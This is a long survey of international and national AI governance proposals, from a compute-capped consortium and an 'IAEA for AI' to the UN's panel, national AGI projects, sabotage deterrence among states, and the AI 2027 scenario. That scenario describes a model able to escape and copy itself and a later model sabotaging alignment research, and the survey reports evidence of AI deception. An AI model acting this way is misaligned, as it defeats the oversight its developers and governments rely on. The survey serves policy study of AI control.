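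In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training models above a compute limit. The three suggested 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion arithmetic steps) per training run. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and governments would track advanced chips and restrict their export.

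Hausenloy and colleagues thought audits of finished systems came too late, because a system might become dangerous during training. Researchers inside the consortium would first try to build systems that they could prove safe and that were as capable as existing ones. They would move on to more capable systems only if this worked, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The site would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, and cut off from the internet.

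A compute limit makes inspection easier because an inspector who finds a forbidden training run doesn't need to test the AI's intentions, which nobody in 2022 could do reliably. The consortium would have to make the hard judgment about safety itself, and no competitor could expose its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that a single center might slow safety research, and suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They also recognized that wide membership conflicts with secrecy, and proposed that many states join the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research.

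Hausenloy and colleagues disagreed with OpenAI about how much surveillance a ban needs. They argued that cloud providers already track the size of customers' training runs, so enforcing the limit domestically would need no new monitoring. That seems right for companies that rent computers, but a government with its own data center has no provider to report it. They also set aside political feasibility, a large omission for a plan that requires the United States and China to give up their most advanced AI projects.

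### Uranium and compute

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that comparing AI governance to nuclear governance was a mistake. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can discover secret work from tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, has uses throughout society, and spreads freely when developers publish it as open source. Afina and Lewis thought this made AI difficult, if not impossible, to contain.

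They also objected that, in June 2023, they saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Governments had founded the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when everyone knew what nuclear weapons did. They preferred an international body modelled on the IPCC, with national regulators reviewing AI products somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines.

Several people replied that chips are the equivalent of uranium. Miles Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors, thought compute might be even easier to monitor. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he wrote that there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips. CyberScoop reported that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument. He would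 control where advanced chips go, license the data centers used for training, and give countries that accept the rules easier access to capable models for peaceful use. This is close to the nuclear bargain, in which countries get help in exchange for accepting safeguards.

The reply works well for training a new frontier model, which takes a huge number of chips in one place, but much less well once the model is trained. Nuclear accountancy relies on stolen uranium going missing, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Trager and colleagues also noted that running a trained model takes far less compute than building one.

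Training is also getting cheaper. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later, and many more organizations could afford it. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their compute limit over time to compensate, but each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under inspection. An agency focused on chips could therefore give a company like Magma useful warning of the next big project for a while, but it could do little about a model that had already leaked.

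### When inspectors find something

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) looked at what happened in the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia after inspectors, or in one case a government, reported a violation. The Syrian and Russian cases came under the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

- **Iran.** The sanctions that followed the IAEA's report in 2006 led to negotiations and then to a deal, in force from 2016, under which Iran cut back its nuclear program and accepted extensive inspections. The United States left in 2018, with the Trump administration arguing among other things that the inspections were too weak. When it reimposed sanctions, the deal lost much of its force.
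- **Syria.** In 2021 the OPCW found that Syria had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention and suspended its privileges. Russia, which supported Syria and has a veto, blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.
- **Russia.** In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. The United States imposed sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

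The Russian case is the most worrying for AI. The OPCW has strong powers on paper, including "challenge inspections" that can begin within 12 hours of notification, but nobody officially investigated, so the process failed before enforcement. In Iran's case, a powerful state on the other side of the bargain abandoned an arrangement that inspectors were monitoring. An AI agency would need protection against both failures, and better inspection technology alone cannot provide it.

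Wasil still thought such an agency could supply trusted facts. He also thought agreements on AI need not last forever, since their purpose would be to give researchers time to learn how to build advanced AI safely. He wrote that nobody knows how long that work would take, and that researchers might have 10, 30 or 50 years for it, depending largely on relations between the great powers. This standard is sensible but harder to meet than it sounds, because an agreement that held for most of the time researchers needed and then collapsed could leave several states close to a dangerous technology with nothing to restrain them.

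In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, Brundage observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, and that this had not prevented the bombing. He argued that an AI agency with access to data centers and a reputation for neutrality would give every developer confidence that the others were at least meeting basic standards, but couldn't settle how to respond to a country that refused to follow the rules.

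Brundage also described a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can count centrifuges more easily than they can tell whether a government has decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had. An AI agency might track the ten largest data centers and still not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. The nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thought the critical step with AI might conceivably take hours or even seconds, and he hoped that trusted AI auditors could eventually help watch for it.

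Broad membership may also weaken an agency's inspections. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, used arms control history to argue that agreements between two parties have tended to include heavy inspection, while those with many members offered more consultation and weaker access. A near-universal AI agency might therefore give most countries membership and a way to raise complaints, but leave real inspection to the few that own the compute. The IAEA is a partial counterexample because it combines broad membership with intrusive inspections, but it inspects most thoroughly the countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Under an AI agency, by contrast, the states with the most advanced AI would have to accept inspection themselves.

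### What the United Nations set up

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was among those who had suggested an agency like the IAEA. In October 2023 the UN formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts who served in a personal capacity. Much of its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), concerned who gets a say in governing AI. Seven rich countries belonged to each of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries belonged to none of them.

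In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI considered an international AI agency but did not include one among its seven recommendations. It thought states might need an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime, it proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund, and a small AI office within the UN Secretariat.

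The General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create the panel and the dialogue, and took another eleven months to agree their terms. Trager and colleagues had hoped that states could settle the structure of a much stronger body within six months of a summit. The result, adopted by consensus in August 2025, was the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its two bodies have these mandates:

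- **The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. It reviews existing research and publishes one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".
- **The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Its co-chairs write a summary.

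The Assembly gave neither body the right to enter a data center, test an unreleased model, demand a company's records or penalise anyone. It limited both to non-military AI and told the Secretariat to support them within existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions. The Advisory Body had wanted states to use the dialogue to share information about serious AI incidents voluntarily, but the Assembly left that out.

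The Panel is close to what Afina and Lewis asked for in 2023. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted the Panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another of Ho's co-authors. Bengio said there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. This weakens the 2023 objection that the danger was hypothetical, though it doesn't prove that such harm will occur. The Panel also warned that it may be too late for governments to act by the time the evidence is clear. An advisory panel has no good way to solve this problem, because its influence depends on evidence.

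Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that institutions like the panel lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers did.

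The co-chairs found four areas of emerging agreement, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the UN's digital technology office (ODET). Delegates broadly accepted that AI could help development, that unequal access to computing power and skills was holding many countries back, that governments must protect human rights and especially children, and that nobody could govern AI alone. The four areas did not include creating an agency. The co-chairs also recorded continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", quoted in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

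In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyers Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns read the countries' statements and found very little about where states might deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. Access to the technology was the theme that united delegates and the one they thought could produce commitments. This makes sense because most UN members have no frontier AI company and are more likely to be short of compute than to be hiding a dangerous training run. But it means the UN's process mostly addresses a different problem from the one that troubled Karnofsky.

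On the day the Dialogue opened, two former members of the Advisory Body, Chesterman and Hall (2026), proposed going further and creating an International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IAIA) in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. Their agency is quite different from the one Karnofsky invented with the same initials. It would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments regulate, and host confidential discussion of frontier risks. It would not license every model, and they did not ask for it to have the power to inspect companies or shut projects down.

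They were partly answering Altman, who four days earlier had called for a US-led forum of governments and technical experts. They complained that he did not mention the UN. In 2023 Altman had wanted an international authority with powers of inspection, so the forum proposal was a considerable retreat, at least in emphasis.

Chesterman and Hall argued that a coalition could start the work without waiting for a universal treaty. It could include countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore, along with scientific institutions and willing companies. They considered the United States and China indispensable in the long run but did not want either to hold up the start. They also thought the main conflict was more between governments and private companies than between East and West.

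Starting small would avoid years of negotiation, and an agency that only shares evidence and standards can do useful work without the superpowers. But its members would have no direct authority over the largest AI developers, so it would know only what American and Chinese companies chose to tell it. Karnofsky's agency has the same weakness because it is a private nonprofit. A small agency might still gain influence if its members made market access depend on its standards, as Trager and colleagues suggested, but Chesterman and Hall did not propose this.

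The next Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must first consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Their findings will go to a wider UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027, where the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

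## National AI projects and threats of sabotage, 2024 to 2025

The UN's panel and dialogue gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous AI project. In June 2024, three months before the General Assembly decided to create them, a former OpenAI researcher named Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series predicting that the US government would soon take charge of the leading project. By March 2025 other strategists were arguing that rival governments would sabotage any such project. In these plans governments both build and police AI, whereas Karnofsky had a company build it and an agency do most of the policing.

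### The case for a government project

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with theft. In the essay *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that AI companies had two things worth stealing, the weights of their models and the research ideas used to train them. He reckoned that the ideas alone could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger, and that thousands of people had access to them with hardly any background checks. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI company, rated itself 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 offered some chance of stopping the most capable states.

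Karnofsky also worried about leaks, but he wanted companies to build very strong security themselves. Aschenbrenner thought they couldn't do enough. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a company's crash program to protect its weights, China could probably steal them if it made the theft its top priority. Getting the chance below 10% would take more or less a government project, since a government can threaten leakers with prison and guard data centers like military bases. Companies also have a commercial reason to skimp on security, because a precaution that slows research by 10% hurts a company whose competitors skip it, even if the country would be better off if every company took it.

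Outsiders can't easily check how bad the theft already is. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) called all the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (infiltrated by Chinese Communist Party spies), but it also warned that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* said that anyone with unrestricted access to a model's weights could copy them trivially. This applies to government employees as much as to company employees. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, protection against the most capable states would slow safety research a lot, along with everything else.

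In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage from superintelligence to the 20-to-30-year technological lead that the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. If superintelligent systems could do decades of military research in a few years, a country that was only a year or two ahead might have a comparable advantage. It might even be able to destroy an adversary's nuclear weapons before they could be launched.

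Aschenbrenner argued that, if that is right, no chief executive should command such a system. He said that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept the American military in check, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

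In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought Washington would probably act as suddenly as it had early in the Covid pandemic, when officials did very little until Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The government could run the Project without nationalizing anything, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud providers and AI companies, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and companies could pursue civilian uses once the most dangerous period was over. Even the vice president hadn't known about the Manhattan Project, and to avoid repeating this, Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm the Project's key officials.

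Aschenbrenner called this a prediction more than a recommendation, though he clearly also wanted it to happen early. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year or less. Someone would have to decide within days, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay the next training run by three months. He admitted he wasn't confident that a government would do this competently. He argued much more convincingly that AI companies are unfit to make such decisions than that a government would make them well.

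### Why Aschenbrenner put the lead before the treaty

Karnofsky's agency would start work before anyone had won the AI race. Aschenbrenner thought an early treaty on AI safety was fanciful, because any country that took the danger seriously would also see how much it could gain by cheating. He contrasted this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with so many thousands of warheads that a secret crash program to build more would not have changed much. A country that secretly broke an AI agreement might gain a decisive advantage in months.

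Aschenbrenner wanted a coalition of democracies to get about two years ahead instead. A country with that lead could spend six months checking that its systems were safe, which it would not dare to do with a lead of only two months. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and others the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise of noninterference if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. His models for the offer included the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so his plan does include something like an international agency, but only as part of the winner's deal.

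This argument extends to countries Karnofsky's hope that careful developers will stay ahead, and it has the same weakness, because everyone can think of themselves as the careful one. Mark Brakel of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute answered the essays in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024), arguing that cooperation with China would serve American interests much better. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) questioned the nuclear precedent. America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and the arms race that followed led to the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put the chance that the crisis would end in disaster at between one in three and even.

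In a footnote to his essay, Aschenbrenner expected a limited period in which countries that were behind could still disable the leader's computers and would have a strong incentive to try. That period would include the moment when the United States became the obvious winner and offered its deal. He hoped that rivals would accept because they had no other option, but they could try sabotage instead.

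Aschenbrenner's political predictions have so far been less accurate than his technical ones. In May 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* judged that most of the technical predictions it examined were right or on track. But the AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed, and the United States had loosened its export controls, though his deadline of 2027 or 2028 had not yet arrived.

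### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The idea reached Congress within six months. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. The first item in the Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). It suggested two practical steps:

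- Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and would provide the money.
- The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, so that suppliers filled those orders before others.

The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is superintelligence. Its recommendation set no safety conditions for either kind of system, such as testing, outside oversight, or a plan for what to do if the system turned out to be uncontrollable. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. The Obsolete Newsletter, written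 by a freelance journalist, objected that the Commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

A year later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's emphasis had changed, at least in public. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opened with a proposal for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. The Commission also recommended tracking technology in advanced chips and a rule letting Chinese customers rent the most powerful exportable chips through the cloud but not buy them. It referred members of Congress to a classified annex on advanced technology competition with China.

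### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The strongest argument against a national project in this period came from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence is a matter of national security. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they asked what China would do while America built superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the AI data company Scale AI.

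Hendrycks and colleagues imagined the Project as a compound in the American desert, easy to see by satellite, where many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals. Its success would put China at America's mercy, and its failure might produce an AI that nobody could control, which would threaten China just as much. Chinese leaders would therefore have reason to stop the Project without knowing which would happen, and American leaders would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues called this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage it.

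They arranged the possible attacks in an escalation ladder:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read developers' messages and get into their phones and offices.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Attackers steal weights, quietly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** Attackers delete code, or disrupt data centers and the power plants that supply them.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or other weapons hit those data centers or power plants.
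5. **Broader hostilities.** A state attacks many data centers at once, or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the default because they thought the superpowers were already in it. Sabotage costs less than protection. Nobody can currently defend a data center above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. Training runs are also so unpredictable that an engineer may not be able to tell an attack from a bug. States could therefore deter one another without first negotiating a treaty.

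They still thought states would have to maintain the standoff deliberately. They said each government should explain in advance how it would escalate, so that rivals wouldn't mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also wanted data centers to be far from cities. Rivals could agree not to fortify the data centers, they suggested, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972 so that each side remained vulnerable.

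The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to open their data centers, since a country with nothing to hide would rather be inspected than hacked. To protect a site's secrets, the inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether it is complying. Karnofsky expected inspection to come first and force to be a last resort, but in this plan states agree to inspection because of the threat of force.

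### Problems with detection, red lines and escalation

Deterrence of this kind depends on a rival noticing the bid in time. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI research runs without human researchers. This would be the hardest thing to notice, because the computers would look much the same from outside as they had before. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the whole effort went only ten times faster than before, it would do a decade's work in a year.

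Hendrycks and colleagues answered that spying on AI companies is easy, and that a single unpatched flaw in an iPhone or in Slack would be enough at most of them. This is plausible, but it means that MAIM relies on the poor security Aschenbrenner wanted to eliminate. They recommended protecting AI secrets from well-funded terrorists, but classed protection from the most capable states as part of a more extreme approach that they rejected. If the United States did secure its laboratories against China, Chinese leaders would have to guess what was happening inside them, and might attack out of fear.

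The red lines are also vague. Developers hand their research over to AI gradually, without a single unmistakable event like a nuclear launch, so one government may see a routine upgrade where another sees a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services, but they list defining the thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no purely technical solution. They also write that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival believes that state's project poses an unacceptable risk, which would let the most nervous government set the limit for everyone.

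Escalation is the most serious problem. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks can sabotage a project with little diplomatic fallout. If physical attacks do prove necessary, they think clear escalation ladders and remote datacenters would limit the damage. But a covert attack that passes for a bug deters nobody, because the victim doesn't know about it, while an attack that everyone recognizes is a clear warning that is also more likely to start a war.

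The Cold War analogy is weaker than it looks, because under mutual assured destruction a country could wait and still retaliate after being hit. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country that waits until its rival has superintelligence may act too late, so its leaders are under pressure to strike early and on poor evidence. The 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear program are a discouraging precedent, because they damaged the program but inspectors also lost access to the bombed sites.

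Under MAIM, a private company such as Magma has less to fear from waiting if governments will disable a reckless foreign competitor. But the company could become a target itself, however careful it is, because a foreign government may not believe in its good intentions or care about them.

MAIM has the advantage of not requiring leaders to trust one another, and a standoff of a few years could give researchers valuable time. Hendrycks and colleagues did not want the standoff to last for decades. They hoped that growing wealth and better relations would let states build superintelligence together, slowly and under joint supervision. The paper covers the standoff in much more detail than the transition to joint development. *AI 2040* later included a related threat, mutually assured compute destruction, in a negotiated deal.

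### How likely is a government project?

Aschenbrenner considered the Project inevitable. In 2025, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to estimate its probability. The organizers invited 26 people to a three-hour online workshop, and 11 attended. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, whose past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory.

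Participants considered the first AI that lets a team do ten weeks of unaided research on AI algorithms in one week. They assumed that someone develops this system in the United States by the end of 2035, and estimated the chance that it comes from a project led by the US government, in which the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model.

The method is called the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each person made a private forecast and then saw everyone else's, along with data on 35 past American technologies. After a group discussion they revised their forecasts, and the organizers averaged the results without requiring anyone to agree.

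The average was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants divided the total among five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Chance | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | The government needn't pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One private contractor | 9% | Companies want to build the system anyway and would welcome the money | The government may not want to favor one company |
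| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private work and hire the researchers | Its laboratories are far behind |
| Company nationalized midway | 4% | A disaster might call for quick action | Strong political opposition |
| Company compelled by law | 3% | A foreign breakthrough might cause alarm | Companies need no compelling |

Participants gave an average 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as the Department of Energy, would control such a project if it existed. Multiplied by their average estimate that there would be a project, this implies a rough 16% chance of a military or intelligence project. One argument for military control is that national security would be the main reason for a project, and the Defense Department has the money. But the Energy Department has more supercomputers, and military control might shut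 out the foreign researchers AI companies depend on.

The historical data implied a higher probability of a government-led project than the panel forecast. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects in the data but only 23% of the notable AI models, and weighting all five categories of past technology equally gave 59%. Eight participants said that the data had raised their forecasts, but most ended close to where they had started. Four discounted the data because they thought the system might arrive before a slow-moving government could organize a project, and four because they thought officials would prefer to leave the work to companies.

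The panel was small and its members disagreed widely, so 34% is best read as evidence that the question is open. The definition is also strict, since it excludes a government that acquires the system after a company has finished it. Officials could also have great influence over a company, as they do in *AI 2027*, without meeting both conditions. The chance of heavy government involvement is therefore higher than 34%. The workshop's organizers concluded that researchers should prepare for both a government project and a private one.

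### Making a government project safer

The Commission wanted a project without safety conditions, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, supplied some. She took no position on whether the United States should have such a project. Her report promises four priorities but sets out three. The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, it should stay able to abandon the race if the evidence looks bad, and its leaders should plan from the beginning for what happens after they succeed. She then proposed seven features:

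- **Information escalation.** Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. They also have an emergency channel and a protected way to dissent.
- **Pause protocols.** Either staff or leaders can call an emergency halt. At set checkpoints, work continues only if the team can make a positive case that it is safe.
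- **Board oversight.** Congress gives a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model.
- **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team audits how the project manages risk, and another, separate from the managers, estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- **A geopolitics division.** Its staff follow rival countries' progress and prepare for crises, including stolen weights, military threats and an attempt by insiders to seize power.
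- **A verification project.** Engineers develop ways to check compliance with a future international agreement, perhaps through features built into AI chips.
- **An automated research plan.** The board limits what AI researchers may do on their own, and human oversight increases as they speed up the work.

The emergency channel has a precedent in CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, around 1959, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. That would help greatly in most emergencies, but even an hour's delay might be too long during an intelligence explosion.

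Several of these features would have the project itself do what Karnofsky wanted the IAIA to do, such as audit developers and order shutdowns. Insiders would have much better access than international inspectors could hope for. But the board and the audit teams would all answer to the same government, which would have started the project to win a race. A pause is hardest to order when a rival seems to be catching up, so Hastings-Woodhouse's verification project may matter more than its place near the end of her list suggests. If leaders can confirm that the other side has also stopped, the board is much more likely to get a pause.

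### An Intelsat for AGI

Other countries would have no vote on Hastings-Woodhouse's board. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposed giving some of them a vote. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that the United States and its partners set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Forethought published it as work in progress, and its author expected many of the details to be wrong.

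The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Votes would depend on investment. The United States would have 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would share another 10%. The rest would be for sale in stages, though companies that bought shares would get no votes.

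The United States would hold more than half the votes, so it could make most decisions alone, by simple majority. Releasing weights, deploying a system or choosing the values that AI should follow would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these decisions. With nine founders, it would need at least five others to pass one, and any four founders could block it. By contrast, no country has a veto on the IAEA's Board.

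The proposal includes safeguards against the American government taking over the finished system, which would make the founders' votes nearly meaningless. It spreads the data centers among the founders, with half in the United States, and fits them with kill switches that every founder's leaders can access. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards are more concrete than anything in Aschenbrenner's plan, but the American government would have plenty of time to look for ways around them in the data centers on its own soil.

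Forethought prefers this to a purely American project mainly because it thinks no single country should control superintelligence, since whoever ran that country could become dictator of the world. Pooling money and chips might also give the coalition a longer lead, and so more time to pause. But a committee of governments may be slow and incompetent, and more members would give spies more ways in. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepted this in exchange for more control over when to stop.

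The United States might not agree. The proposal offers it cost-sharing, foreign talent and first claim on advanced chips. The partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. The author thought such threats far-fetched at the time, but expected governments to behave very differently if they believed they were about to lose all their power.

Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The proposal encourages China to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Chinese leaders might still see the project as an American-controlled monopoly that includes allies, and under MAIM they would then have the same reason to sabotage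 it as a purely American project.

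## Officials and the Oversight Committee in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, a month after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described how governments might deter one another's AI projects. *AI 2027* forecasts how one government might handle its own AI projects. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is in roughly Magma's position but has much less time to wait. Karnofsky gave Magma a lead of at least six months, whereas OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the scenario, when it first finds serious signs that its best AI is working against it.

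Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write AI 2027. They set the story in 2027 because that was the single most likely year in their forecasts, but their median dates were later, so the order of events matters more than the dates.

### From a defense contract to a leaked memo

Government involvement starts in late 2026 with ordinary procurement. The Defense Department hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, under a contract with the same DX priority rating that the US-China Commission had recommended to Congress. Kokotajlo and his co-writers weren't at all confident about this detail and included it to be concrete. Congress passes no law to regulate OpenBrain, and the government imposes nearly all of its later demands on the company by adding to this contract.

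In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that its new model, Agent-2, could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped. About 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 officials know what the model can do. Fifteen of the officials work in the White House, thirty in the defense, energy and cybersecurity agencies, and only five in the US AI Safety Institute, the one body among these whose main job is to evaluate AI.

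OpenBrain briefs the government in February, largely because only the executive branch could still stop it. Officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. Someone raises nationalization, but the President listens to advisers from the technology industry, who oppose it, and settles for stricter security terms in the contract.

Chinese spies then steal Agent-2's weights, copying them in 25 pieces in under two hours. The White House responds by placing military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a site cut off from outside networks. AI 2027 differs here from the forecast by Hendrycks and colleagues, who thought sabotaging AI projects would be much easier than protecting them.

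By May the contract requires security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they will talk to the press. The government's only real oversight of the AI's safety depends on a later leak, which these actions make less likely.

In August, with AIs now doing most of OpenBrain's research, the White House tightens export controls and wiretaps employees. It also makes plans in case the American lead is threatened:

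- The President could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives him power over private industry, to hand rival companies' data centers to OpenBrain. This would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.
- The Pentagon could attack Chinese data centers with conventional weapons.
- OpenBrain and the government could shut down data centers in an emergency if an AI seemed to be going rogue. A much smaller group of officials works on this plan, and most of the government considers the danger unlikely.

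Diplomats also sketch an arms control treaty, but officials would rather extend the lead, and Chinese approaches come to nothing.

In September OpenBrain's alignment researchers find evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging their work. In October someone leaks their memo on the evidence to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House, which already feared that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful, expands its contract with the company once more to create an Oversight Committee.

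### A vote of six to four

The Oversight Committee in AI 2027 is a joint management body made up of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but gives up when the company's employees protest.

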